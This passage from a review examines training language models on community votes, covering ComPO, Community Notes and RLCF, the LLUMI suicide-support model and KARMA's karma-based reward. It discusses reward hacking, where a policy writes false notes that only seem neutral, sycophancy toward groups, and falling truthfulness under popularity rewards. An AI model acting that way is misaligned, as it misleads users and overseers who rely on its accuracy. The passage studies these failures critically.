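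The subreddit's name improved the reward model's accuracy by at most 1.2 points, probably because the question often indicates the community already. A question about string theory, for example, is more likely to come from a physics subreddit. In a later analysis, Kumar and colleagues found that the name helped the policy less when a classifier could guess the subreddit from the question. Better vote prediction also doesn't guarantee a better policy. In the KARMA experiment, described in a later section, subreddit data improved prediction but harmed the trained model.

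### Results with ComPO

Kumar and colleagues first trained Llama 2 7B to imitate the preferred comments, then applied DPO. They call the version with subreddit names ComPO. For each question, GPT-4 compared two responses and chose the one it predicted would get more up-votes in the question's subreddit.

ComPO beat plain DPO in all five groups, and giving it the wrong community name made its responses worse in every group. This effect was largest in politics, where one would expect communities to disagree most. With the imitation stage alone, the model learned little from the names, and win rates were close to 50 per cent in most groups. The model seems to need examples of what a community rejects as well as what it likes.

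ComPO and plain DPO did almost equally well against the imitation model that was given the names. In finance, ComPO won 58.4 per cent of comparisons and plain DPO won 58.2 per cent, while in history plain DPO did slightly better. If ComPO's responses were clearly better than plain DPO's, they would probably have beaten this common opponent more often. ComPO's advantage may consist of small differences that show up only when GPT-4 compares the two directly.

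The researchers also recruited people to judge responses for eight subreddits, with about 30 examples from each and three annotators per example. The annotators preferred ComPO 46.5 per cent of the time and plain DPO 37.1 per cent, and rated the rest as ties. ComPO led 50.6 to 27.6 in r/Conservative and 51.1 to 36.7 in r/AskWomen, but results in history were mixed, even though ComPO had its biggest win there when GPT-4 was the judge.

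About 42 per cent of the annotators were new to the subreddit they judged, and those who weren't already members spent five to ten minutes reading its posts and looking at vote counts. Agreement among the annotators was modest, at 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For ComPO, 14.2 per cent of responses were marked as gibberish or repetitive by at least one annotator, against 18.8 per cent for plain DPO, so neither policy was close to being a usable assistant.

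### Does this teach a model to please each group?

A model that learns what r/Conservative and r/askliberal up-vote could end up telling each community what it already believes. Kumar and colleagues themselves warn that such a model could pick up a community's stereotypes, reinforce echo chambers and alienate members who disagree with the majority. In an informal post, *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback*, a self-described non-expert fears that models tuned on community feedback will treat a claim as true because the group endorses it, and will discourage people from holding unpopular ideas.

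The objection is much stronger for facts than for style. If r/AskHistorians wants sources and r/personalfinance wants practical steps, a model that follows their wishes is useful. But if two political communities disagree about whether an election was fair, a model that gives each its preferred answer is being sycophantic towards a group, and at least one of its answers must be wrong. ComPO treats both cases the same way because both appear in its data as votes.

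Leaving out the community's name doesn't solve the problem, though, because the model then learns a blend of the communities' tastes, and whichever community supplies the most pairs has the most influence. Gender and sexuality subreddits, for instance, supply just over half of ComPRed. Including the name at least lets a developer choose whose preferences the model should follow and see what changes under a different name.

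The experiments can't show how serious the danger is, because GPT-4 and the annotators judged which response would get more votes in the subreddit. A false answer that its members would enjoy therefore counts as a success. A better test would use questions with known answers and check whether accuracy changes with the subreddit name. One possible remedy, from the informal post, is to reward a model for pointing out that a claim is disputed and for acknowledging opposing views, whatever the user believes.

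ComPO also treats each subreddit as if its members agreed, although He and colleagues had found that the majority vote predicts individual votes fairly poorly. Using a subreddit's name can't separate members who disagree, and it doesn't correct for herding or for comments that few people saw.

### Ratings from people who usually disagree

Community Notes, X's fact-checking programme, takes nearly the opposite approach to ComPO. It uses information about raters to find what opposing groups both accept. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if its score passes a threshold. YouTube, TikTok and Meta have adopted or tested similar systems.

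Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the scoring model, which goes back to *Birdwatch* (2022), a paper that takes its title from the programme's original name. The model predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline for all ratings and $i_u$ is the rater's leniency, or tendency to rate notes as helpful. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are $f_u$ and $f_n$, and their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they clash. X uses the remaining term, $i_n$, as the note's helpfulness score.

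Suppose ten people rate two notes. Eight have a viewpoint of +1 and two have a viewpoint of −1. The baseline is 0.4, and everyone is equally lenient ($i_u = 0$).

| | Ratings from the eight | Ratings from the two | Plain average | Note viewpoint $f_n$ | Helpfulness score $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 8 helpful | 2 not helpful | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Note Q | 6 helpful, 2 not helpful | 1 helpful, 1 somewhat helpful | 0.75 | 0 | 0.35 |

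For note P, the model must predict 1 for the larger group and 0 for the smaller one. A helpfulness score of 0.10 and a viewpoint of 0.50 give exactly these values, because $0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1$ and $0.4 + 0.1 - 0.5 = 0$. For note Q, both groups average 0.75, so the viewpoint is 0 and the helpfulness score is $0.75 - 0.4 = 0.35$.

P wins on a plain average, and would win on most forums, but the model gives Q a much higher score. The size of the larger group made no difference. If 800 people with a viewpoint of +1 had called P helpful, the model would still have attributed their ratings to a shared viewpoint. This addresses the problem of a one-sided pool of voters, which neither timestamps nor vote weighting can correct.

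The model corrects for leniency in a similar way. If a rater tends to rate notes 0.2 higher than other people do, the model leaves the extra 0.2 out of the note's score. This reduces the influence of people who approve of everything.

The real system estimates people's viewpoints, along with all the other terms, from the whole history of ratings. The estimated viewpoints line up closely with political left and right. The system also penalises large helpfulness scores, so a note needs a good number of ratings to get one. If the penalty had the weight of five ratings (an invented figure), note Q would score about 0.23 after ten ratings and 0.33 after a hundred, even if opinions of it stayed the same.

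### What the notes model can't correct

That penalty keeps X from publishing a note based on only a few votes, but it brings back the advantage of posting early. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that earlier notes get more exposure and more ratings. A late note can therefore score lower than an early one of the same quality.

A note that repeats a false claim can score well if both sides believe the claim, and a true note can fail if one side hates it. The method also depends on which viewpoints it measures. If the main division among raters is between left and right, the model might miss disagreements between experts and beginners.

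A developer also can't apply the method to most of the vote data in this field. The method requires each person's ratings of many different notes, but Reddit and Stack Exchange scores are totals. The public votes that He and colleagues collected are an exception.

### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

Li and colleagues, who include members of the Community Notes team at X, proposed using these ratings to train language models that write notes, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). A reward model would first learn to predict how different types of user would rate a draft. The system would then combine these predictions into an expected helpfulness score and train the language model to raise it. People would continue to rate the finished notes and decide which ones X shows.

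Predicting the ratings, instead of training directly on published scores, would let the system score every draft with the same simulated panel of raters, so a draft wouldn't lose reward because it came from a late note with few ratings. Li and colleagues don't discuss this advantage.

The paper discusses two ways the training could go wrong. If helpfulness ratings don't track accuracy perfectly, the policy could learn to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are false, which would be reward hacking. It could also settle on a single bland style that offends nobody. The paper suggests adding a reward for notes that try a new style or line of research, though that would give the policy something else to exploit.

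No paper appears to report training a model on Community Notes ratings in this way. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a different method, in which a model learns from citations which work a research community received better. Like up-votes, citations don't show whether the approval came from people who usually disagree with each other.

But researchers have tested notes from language models that had no such training. Li and Bakker built a system that searches the web and X, writes a note and checks it. They ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the system's notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes on the scale from 0 to 1. Among right-leaning raters, the estimated advantage was only about 0.01.

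X still published a smaller share of the machine-written notes than of the human-written ones, 13 per cent against 18 per cent. Timing explains at least part of this gap. X made posts available to the system only after enough users had flagged them, and where a post had both kinds of note, the human note came first two thirds of the time. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the machine-written notes averaged 0.21 and the human-written ones 0.18. RLCF would therefore have to improve on a prompted model that already does well, and the clearest room for improvement is with right-leaning raters.

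X also uses feedback to revise individual notes. In Collaborative Notes, a feature introduced in February 2026, the language model Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok rewrites it. This changes the note without training the model. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied the feature's first three months and found that notes became more helpful as Grok revised them, though often unevenly. But only 1.8 per cent of these collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 per cent of notes written by AI alone and 9.0 per cent of human notes.

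The collaborative notes mostly covered posts that had no other notes, so those posts may have been harder. Ratings were also scarce. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer across all versions, and only 41 per cent of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second.

Participants were more politically polarised than other raters and had rated far more notes, an average of 936 compared with 252. Suggestions from the most partisan participants were associated with smaller improvements. A model trained on this feedback would learn mainly from a small group of very active users, as it would on Reddit. The rating model can adjust for their politics and leniency, but it can't supply the opinions of people who never rate.

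## LLUMI: votes from a crisis-support community

Votes are most attractive where good annotation is hardest to get. Clinicians would be the ideal annotators for a model meant to help people with suicidal thoughts, but few have time to label thousands of replies, and the material is sensitive. In May 2026, a research team introduced LLUMI, which starts from Reddit votes instead. The team built it on Mistral-7B, an open model small enough for a support organisation to run on its own computers, so users' messages don't have to go to an outside company.

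The votes come from r/SuicideWatch, a subreddit where people describe suicidal thoughts and strangers reply. One part of LLUMI drafts a reply to a post, and the other revises a reply that a person has drafted. The team intends both as writing aids for volunteers, who would still decide what to post.

### From 310,000 comments to 4,390 comparisons

The researchers began with more than 310,000 post-comment pairs. They first trained the drafting model to imitate 42,503 examples, then used DPO to teach it which replies were better. To build preference pairs from votes, they took the preferred comment from the top 2 per cent and the rejected one from the bottom 15 per cent, and required a gap of at least 15 points between them. This produced at most 4,390 pairs, or about one for every 70 comments they started with.

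The forum's small threads help explain the low yield. Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces Through the Lens of Interpersonal Theory*, counted 2.5 comments per post on r/SuicideWatch, and a fifth of posts had none. If scores didn't depend on the thread, a post with three comments would have a 1.6 per cent chance of containing both a top-2-per-cent comment and a bottom-15-per-cent one, compared with 32 per cent for a post with 20 comments. Busy threads also have more voters, which makes a 15-point gap more likely. The model therefore probably learned mostly from a few popular threads and almost nothing from the typical post with two or three replies.

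A lower threshold would have produced more pairs, but noisier ones. Even a 15-point gap doesn't mean that readers disliked the losing comment. A comment that nobody voted on, and perhaps hardly anyone saw, would keep its starting score of 1 and lose to a comment with a score of 16.

The team also paired top human comments with the model's own drafts, much as Anthropic had done in 2021. Votes helped select the human comments, but no voter compared them with the drafts.

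For a second round of DPO, the researchers used 675 pairs based on guided ratings by crowdworkers, or about one for every six or seven pairs based on votes.

### The human ratings

The researchers recruited raters through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Raters scored each reply from 1 to 5 on readability, empathy, connection with the poster, practical guidance and safety. The researchers tested the model before and after training it on the crowdworker pairs. Both tests also included community comments and replies from GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI.

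| Criterion | Test | Community comments | GPT-5-nano | LLUMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Before crowdworker pairs | 2.69 | 3.87 | 3.98 |
| Connection | After | 1.94 | 3.97 | 4.06 |
| Practical guidance | Before | 2.28 | 4.39 | 4.04 |
| Practical guidance | After | 1.80 | 4.32 | 4.24 |
| Safety | Before | 3.15 | 4.52 | 4.47 |
| Safety | After | 2.95 | 4.59 | 4.49 |

LLUMI scored 49 per cent higher than the community comments on empathy in the first test and 106 per cent higher in the second, where it scored 4.41 and GPT-5-nano scored 4.34. Its lead over the comments on readability was smaller, at 22 per cent in the first test and 15 per cent in the second.

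The crowdworker pairs helped less than the growth in LLUMI's lead over the community suggests. On connection, for example, the lead grew from 48 to 109 per cent mainly because the community's score fell by 0.75 points, while LLUMI's own score hardly changed. Against the community's score from the first test, the later model's lead would have been 51 per cent.

GPT-5-nano is a better point of comparison because its scores were similar in both tests. On practical guidance, LLUMI was 0.35 points behind it before training on the crowdworker pairs and 0.08 behind afterwards. That is a useful gain from only 675 pairs. On connection and safety, the gap between the two models barely changed. The researchers call the improvement from this stage modest.

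### Did the votes do the work?

The ratings show that a small model can write replies that crowdworkers like about as much as GPT-5-nano's, but not that it learned to do so from votes. The raters didn't see replies from Mistral before its forum training, so there is no way to tell how much any of the training helped. They also didn't see replies from the version that had only learned to imitate comments, so the effect of the vote comparisons can't be separated from the effect of training on human comments.

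The missing baseline would not have been hard to produce. *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (2025) had already compared 138,758 comments from 55 mental-health communities on Reddit with replies from Mistral-7B and two other models, which were simply given the posts as prompts.

The ratings also give reason to doubt that the forum supplied most of what made LLUMI's responses good. Raters gave community comments 2.28 for practical guidance, so a model that had only learned to write like the community should have scored about the same. LLUMI scored 4.04 before it was trained on any crowdworker pairs. DPO can make a model better than its training examples, so the votes may explain part of this gap. But Mistral could probably already write warm, structured advice, and LLUMI was prompted to be supportive, empathetic and helpful.

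The researchers also tested LLUMI on 100 mental-health questions from CounselBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. LLUMI scored 4.74 out of 5 overall, compared with 4.57 for GPT-4, 4.89 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 5.00 for Llama 3.3, a general model with ten times as many parameters. The scores for the other models came from an earlier paper. The researchers describe the result as evidence for a model trained purely on community feedback. It is a good result for a small model, but Mistral's score without the forum training is again missing. LLUMI also had the worst score of the four for unsolicited medical advice, at 0.10 against 0.01 to 0.05, although 100 questions are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference.

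Length could explain some of LLUMI's high ratings. Community comments in the comparison averaged 215 words, while the final model's replies averaged 331, even though it was prompted to give concise support. A longer reply has more room for sympathy and suggestions, and the ratings were not adjusted for length. The 215-word average is surprising, because Shimgekar and colleagues found an average of 22 words and a median of 11 on the same forum. By that average, LLUMI's replies were about 15 times as long as the forum's comments.

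Without a version trained on crowdworker pairs alone, we also can't tell how much annotation the votes saved. The 675 pairs might have been enough without any votes, or thousands might have been needed.

### The model that revises drafts

The second part of LLUMI is a model that revises drafts, and it mainly learned to imitate GPT-5-nano. The researchers chose posts with more than ten comments and picked up to three comments from each at random. GPT-5-nano rewrote these comments to be more supportive, and Mistral learned to produce the rewrites. Votes played no part in choosing the comments or the better versions. When the finished model revises a draft, the system also shows it rewritten comments from similar posts.

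Raters preferred its revisions to the original comments in 173 of 211 comparisons, or 82 per cent. GPT-5-nano's own revisions won 85 per cent of their comparisons. The revisions also lengthened the comments from an average of 33 words to 112.

The ratings only weakly support the team's claim that the revisions preserve the writer's meaning and style. Raters gave LLUMI 2.89 out of 5 for consistency with the original's content and 2.67 for consistency with its style, both slightly below the middle of the scale. GPT-5-nano scored about the same on style and slightly higher on content. A volunteer who wants help with wording might get a reply that no longer sounds like them.

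The instructions for the rewrites are more worrying. To make the replies sound like an ordinary Reddit user's, they barred GPT-5-nano from suggesting a hotline or any other crisis resource, and the model trained on its rewrites received the same instruction. A model that drafts replies for suicidal people should be able to recognise when someone needs urgent help, even if repeating a hotline number in every comment can feel impersonal and a platform could display one separately.

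### Why the community scored so low

LLUMI's raters gave community comments much lower scores than machine-written replies on almost everything. One possible explanation is that votes are a poor way to find good comments, but *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; a different Kumar from the lead author of *COMPO*) found a similar gap with comments at the very top of their threads. The study compared the highest-scoring comment on each of 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a subreddit about self-discipline, with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters had experience giving advice, for example as teachers, fitness coaches or counsellors, and didn't know who had written each reply. They ranked both models above the top comments, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit.

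GPT-4o and GPT-5 beat popular Reddit comments without special training on that subreddit's votes. However, Kumar and colleagues excluded posts about self-harm, and what works for someone who can't stick to a routine may not work for someone in crisis.

Another explanation is that the raters and the forum have different ideas of a good reply. Practical guidance was the community's weakest criterion in both of LLUMI's tests. But according to Shimgekar and colleagues, the forum's guidelines advise against recommending particular therapies, medications or self-help strategies. A commenter who follows these guidelines and simply keeps the poster company will get a lower rating from a crowdworker looking for practical guidance. A short message from someone who has been through the same thing may also mean more to the poster than to a paid rater.

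Expert judgements give some reason to distrust the crowdworkers' enthusiasm for machine-written replies. In the study by Shimgekar and colleagues, psychologists reviewed GPT-4o's replies to 200 posts from the forum. They found no overtly harmful replies, but many were generic. When someone described bad experiences with therapy, for instance, the model often recommended professional help without acknowledging those experiences. The researchers also warned that people in acute distress might struggle with replies four or five times as long as human ones. The psychologists were co-authors and reached their ratings by consensus, so the result needs independent confirmation.

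None of this makes voters better judges than crowdworkers. Both groups are mostly bystanders, and neither finds out whether a reply helped.

### Does an up-vote mark safe advice?

The LLUMI team defends its choice of r/SuicideWatch largely by pointing to the forum's moderation. The forum bans guilt-tripping, "tough love" and encouragement of suicide, and Shimgekar and colleagues counted eight active moderators. *Automatic extraction of informal topics from online suicidal ideation*, an independent study of posts from 2008 to 2016, also found that the forum was unusually clean and that moderators quickly removed harassing and off-topic comments. The LLUMI team accepts that the same method could teach a model harmful behaviour if it used votes from a community that rewards such behaviour.

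Moderators, rather than voters, make it less likely that a dangerous comment will be popular. But if they remove the worst replies, the losing comments in the training pairs will mostly be dull or overlooked, and the training data, like Stanford's dataset, will contain few examples of dangerous advice marked as worse.

Moderation also does not catch everything. Shimgekar and colleagues quote a commenter who told a person at high risk that life was not worth living. LLUMI's own raters also gave the community comments only about 3 out of 5 for safety. Either some of the comments were less safe than the moderation argument implies, or the raters marked them down for being blunt.

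Takizawa, Abedin and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results elsewhere on Reddit. *Evidence-Based Alignment of Reddit Peer Advice for Depression and Anxiety* compared the top comments on r/mentalhealth with clinical guidelines. Most of the advice agreed with the guidelines, and the most common suggestion was to seek professional help. But crisis advice was sometimes too vague or not urgent enough. It made up only 5 per cent of the depression group and 2.5 per cent of the anxiety group, or about 20 comments in total, so this is thin evidence about the kind of post that LLUMI has to answer. The study also looked at only one comment per post, so it can't show whether popular comments gave better advice than less popular ones.

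The LLUMI researchers say that up-votes can reflect visibility, writing style or what feels good to bystanders, and they recommend combining votes with expert review. They did not measure whether anyone in distress was better off. Their safety question is also limited. It asks only whether a reply avoids harmful, judgemental or risky suggestions, so a warm reply that misses a sign of immediate danger could still get the top score.

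In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), 43 practising therapists and trainees helped assess OLMo-2-32b, an open general-purpose model, using criteria developed by clinicians. As a user showed more signs of suicide risk during a conversation, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking, which is the opposite of good clinical practice. Neither votes on individual comments nor LLUMI's ratings of single replies could reveal this fault. Clinicians could check the votes more directly by rating high- and low-scoring comments from the same threads without seeing the scores.

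## KARMA: reinforcement learning on predicted Reddit karma

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model on Reddit votes alone and used it to train six language models by reinforcement learning. They tested each model before and after this training, a comparison that LLUMI's evaluation lacked. They hoped the models would get better at "reading the room", for example recognising when a joke would suit a conversation. They also checked whether the models stayed truthful, and for the most part the models did not.

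### What counted as a good comment

Scott and Roberts took about 80,000 posts and 400,000 comments from the Pushshift archive of Reddit, after removing explicit, non-English and non-text material. The data came from 14,000 communities, with fewer than 30 comments per community on average. It covers far more communities than Stanford's dataset, which draws on 18 subreddits, but has far fewer comments from each.

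Scott and Roberts labelled single comments instead of building preference pairs. A comment counted as rewarding if its score was at least 40 per cent of the score of the comment it replied to, so a reply to a comment with 50 points needed at least 20. They chose a relative threshold to adjust for the size of each community.

Replies start with a score of 1, so under this rule a reply to a comment with 1 or 2 points passes without any votes, while a reply with 300 points fails if its parent has 1,000. The rule also doesn't account for timing, so a good reply posted after most readers have left will often fail.

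The reward model was a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama. Its input was the post, the parent comment, some of the other replies and the comment being scored, and its output was the probability that the comment was rewarding. The researchers removed subreddit names, authors and posting times, and formatted each conversation like a chat with an assistant.

The model labelled 70.8 per cent of unseen comments correctly and had an F1 score of 0.717. F1 combines the share of comments labelled rewarding that really were rewarding with the share of rewarding comments that the model found. Both scores are hard to judge because the paper doesn't give the proportion of comments that were rewarding. If it was 56 per cent, a model that called every comment rewarding would get about the same F1 score.

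The third figure, an AUC of 0.75, is more informative. It means that if we draw one rewarding and one non-rewarding comment at random, the model gives the rewarding one a higher probability 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the two comments will usually come from different conversations, so the model may partly be recognising conversations in which replies do well.

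### Two sets of prompts

Scott and Roberts trained the policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In one condition, the prompts came from UltraChat, a curated set of ordinary chat conversations, so Reddit could influence the policy only through the reward. In the other condition, the policy replied to Reddit conversations. Comparing the two conditions should show whether any harm comes from the votes or from exposure to Reddit's text.

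The table gives each model's scores before and after training on ordinary chat prompts. Higher is better for humour, sentiment and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Scott and Roberts treat lower as better for the other three.

| Model | Humour | Sentiment | Toxicity | Stereotypes | Sycophancy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 0.498 → 0.514 | 0.584 → 0.620 | 0.058 → 0.041 | −0.133 → −0.239 | 0.482 → 0.383 | 0.393 → 0.391 |
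| Falcon 7B | 0.512 → 0.528 | 0.629 → 0.634 | 0.068 → 0.038 | −0.123 → −0.268 | 0.470 → 0.355 | 0.653 → 0.643 |
| Llama 8B | 0.509 → 0.512 | 0.532 → 0.526 | 0.069 → 0.070 | 0.023 → −0.026 | 0.998 → 1.011 | 0.541 → 0.537 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.489 → 0.500 | 0.298 → 0.306 | 0.095 → 0.061 | −0.192 → −2.070 | 0.001 → −0.011 | 0.198 → 0.192 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.500 → 0.501 | 0.376 → 0.429 | 0.071 → 0.053 | −0.200 → −0.431 | −0.002 → −0.012 | 0.233 → 0.229 |
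| Pythia 6.9B | 0.499 → 0.510 | 0.368 → 0.384 | 0.078 → 0.039 | −0.207 → −0.240 | −0.003 → −0.010 | 0.248 → 0.241 |

Humour scores rose for all six models, and Scott and Roberts report that the gains are statistically significant. But in the usual form of this test, a model judges whether a short text is a joke, and half of the texts are, so guessing would score 0.5. The best score in the table is 0.528, and the best after training on Reddit conversations was 0.535. On a large test set, a gain can be statistically significant even if the model can still barely recognise a joke. Scott and Roberts also claim better humour in the abstract of a companion paper, *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Language Models with Social Feedback* (2026), although *KARMA* describes that paper as having no empirical evaluation.

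The results for sentiment, where the model judges the feeling a text expresses, are a little better. Five of the six models improved with ordinary chat prompts, but only Falcon 1B improved with Reddit conversations. The toxicity results are the most encouraging. With chat prompts, toxicity fell for every model except Llama and roughly halved for the largest Falcon and Pythia models. With Reddit conversations, it fell for the three Pythia models but rose for Llama and both Falcon models.

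The stereotype scores are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't define their scale. The test compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotypical sentence and its anti-stereotypical counterpart. If zero means no preference, then five of the six models already leaned towards the anti-stereotypical sentences and training pushed them further from neutral, which isn't obviously an improvement. Scott and Roberts also found that training on chat prompts did not reduce racial bias, which they suspect came from the reward itself.

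Sycophancy fell for both Falcon models, and it fell further with Reddit conversations (to 0.182 and 0.210) than with chat prompts. Llama's score rose slightly with chat prompts and by about a tenth with Reddit conversations, while the Pythia scores stayed close to zero. Across the six models, the change with chat prompts was not statistically significant. So this experiment doesn't show that a vote-based reward makes models more or less sycophantic.

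Half of these models are from the 2023 Pythia family, and the smallest has only 70 million parameters. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 0.25, and no Pythia model reached that even before the training. Results for such weak models are poor evidence of how the same reward would affect a current assistant.

### The loss of truthfulness

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in TruthfulQA to catch models repeating popular misconceptions. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered that you may develop arthritis, which is false but widely believed. TruthfulQA is therefore a natural test for a reward based on popularity. In the table, higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

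| Model | Before training | After ordinary chat prompts | After Reddit conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| Llama 8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

All six models became less truthful after training on ordinary chat prompts. Scott and Roberts argue that Reddit's text can't be the cause, because the policies in this condition weren't exposed to any. They also considered whether PPO had made the models lose knowledge, but MMLU scores fell by at most 0.01. They conclude that the reward caused the decline, because comments that do well across many communities tend not to be strictly accurate.

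This is plausible because a confident reply that repeats what everyone believes may well get more votes than a dull correction. This bias would be systematic, so collecting more votes couldn't fix it. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) also found that models trained to win over audiences produced more disinformation.

The paper's abstract claims that factuality fell in every condition, but its table shows that all three Pythia models became more factual after training on Reddit conversations, two of them by a lot. The Reddit and UltraChat conditions used the same reward model, and its training data is much more like Reddit conversations than like UltraChat. If the reward favours popular falsehoods, the drop in factuality should be at least as clear with Reddit conversations as with UltraChat.

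The improvement is also suspicious. Pythia 70M and Pythia 1B started almost 6 points apart and finished at −5.435 and −5.436. Their stereotype scores in this condition were identical, at −0.321. Both models may have collapsed into the same kind of short, empty reply, or there may be a mistake in the evaluation. Either way, these two results are only weak evidence that Reddit conversations make a model more truthful, and they make the other scores harder to trust.

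### Other explanations for the fall

The MMLU check is informative only for the Falcon models and Llama, because the Pythia models had no measurable knowledge on this test to lose. Even where it is informative, a model can keep its knowledge but use it less carefully, since choosing the right option in an exam question doesn't require resisting a popular myth in conversation.

Another possibility is that preference training often lowers TruthfulQA scores, whoever supplies the preferences. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained three Pythia models and Llama 7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of guided annotations with no votes. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25 per cent across the models and two training methods, PPO and DPO. Most of the drop came from an earlier step, in which the models learned to imitate the preferred replies. Scott and Roberts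 don't report such a step, so this can't be the whole explanation for their result. But models can also lose truthfulness after preference training that uses no votes.

The policies might also have learned to make more claims without learning to favor false ones. In the original version of TruthfulQA, "No comment" counts as a truthful answer, so a model that always gave it would get a perfect truthfulness score. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured how informative the answers were, but Scott and Roberts did not. A reward for engaging replies would discourage answers like "No comment", so the model would make more claims, and some of them would be wrong.

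Their scoring is a problem as well. Standard TruthfulQA scores are percentages or run from 0 to 1, while Scott and Roberts report negative numbers without saying what they measure. Numbers of this size could be logarithms of probabilities, such as the log-probability of a short reference answer. If so, the reward alone would struggle to explain falls of 8 to 14 points. Under the penalised objective from the first section, the best possible policy is

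$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{ref}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward model's output lies between 0 and 1, and Scott and Roberts set $\beta$ to 0.5. The exponential then lies between 1 and $e^2$, and so does $Z(x)$, so no reply's log-probability can change by more than 2. A change of 14 would mean that PPO had overshot, or that training had affected TruthfulQA questions in ways the reward never asked for. This is only a rough check, because it assumes that the researchers did not rescale the reward.

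In the Reddit condition, the text itself may also have contributed to the fall in truthfulness. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) mainly studied posts written by AI agents, but for comparison they trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a capable open model, on about 232,000 samples from Reddit, without using votes. The model's score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell from 36.6 per cent to about 21, which is close to guessing. Imitating Reddit's text can therefore damage truthfulness without any reward for popularity. This can't explain the fall with chat prompts, though, and it makes the Pythia models' gains even more surprising.

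Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations without training another policy, by giving the reward model a true and a false answer to the same question and seeing which it scores higher. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a post by the benchmark's creators, provides one correct and one incorrect answer per question, matched in length and format where possible. If KARMA's reward model usually scored the misconception higher, that would strongly support Scott and Roberts's explanation. Something in the training would be the more likely cause if the true answer usually scored higher.

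Training a policy with a reward model that learned from shuffled labels would show how much damage PPO does on its own. Training another policy on the same prompts, with a reward model of the same size that learned from guided annotation, would show whether votes do more harm than annotators' choices.

### A better predictor that trained a worse policy

Scott and Roberts then built another reward model that took the subreddit and the date and time of posting as inputs. It predicted votes better, with F1 rising from 0.717 to 0.752 and AUC from 0.750 to 0.772. They used it to train Falcon 1B and Pythia 1B.

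| Model | Test | Before training | Reward from text only | Reward with subreddit and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | Humour | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.491 |
| Falcon 1B | Stereotypes | −0.133 | −0.239 | −0.226 |
| Falcon 1B | Toxicity | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| Falcon 1B | Sycophancy | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.593 |
| Pythia 1B | Humour | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Pythia 1B | Stereotypes | −0.200 | −0.431 | −0.300 |
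| Pythia 1B | Toxicity | 0.071 | 0.053 | −0.018 |
| Pythia 1B | Sycophancy | −0.002 | −0.012 | −0.015 |

Falcon did worse on all four tests with the more accurate reward model than with the text-only one, and worse on three of them than before any training. Pythia's results were mixed. Its toxicity score of −0.018 may be a misprint, since toxicity scores normally run from 0 to 1. The finding therefore depends mostly on one small model, and the paper doesn't report truthfulness for this version.

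Scott and Roberts attribute the result to shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses this term for rules that work on data like the training data but fail elsewhere. One of its examples is a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. The system's predictions were fairly good, but it had learned little about pneumonia and did badly on scans from new hospitals.

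A subreddit's name can work like the metal token. If 70 per cent of replies pass the 40 per cent rule in one subreddit and 30 per cent in another, and both supply equally many replies, a reward model could label 70 per cent of them correctly from the name alone. KARMA's text-only model labelled about the same share correctly. During PPO, however, the policy learns which of its possible replies to a prompt score higher. A reward based only on the name would give all of those replies the same score, so the policy would learn nothing from it.

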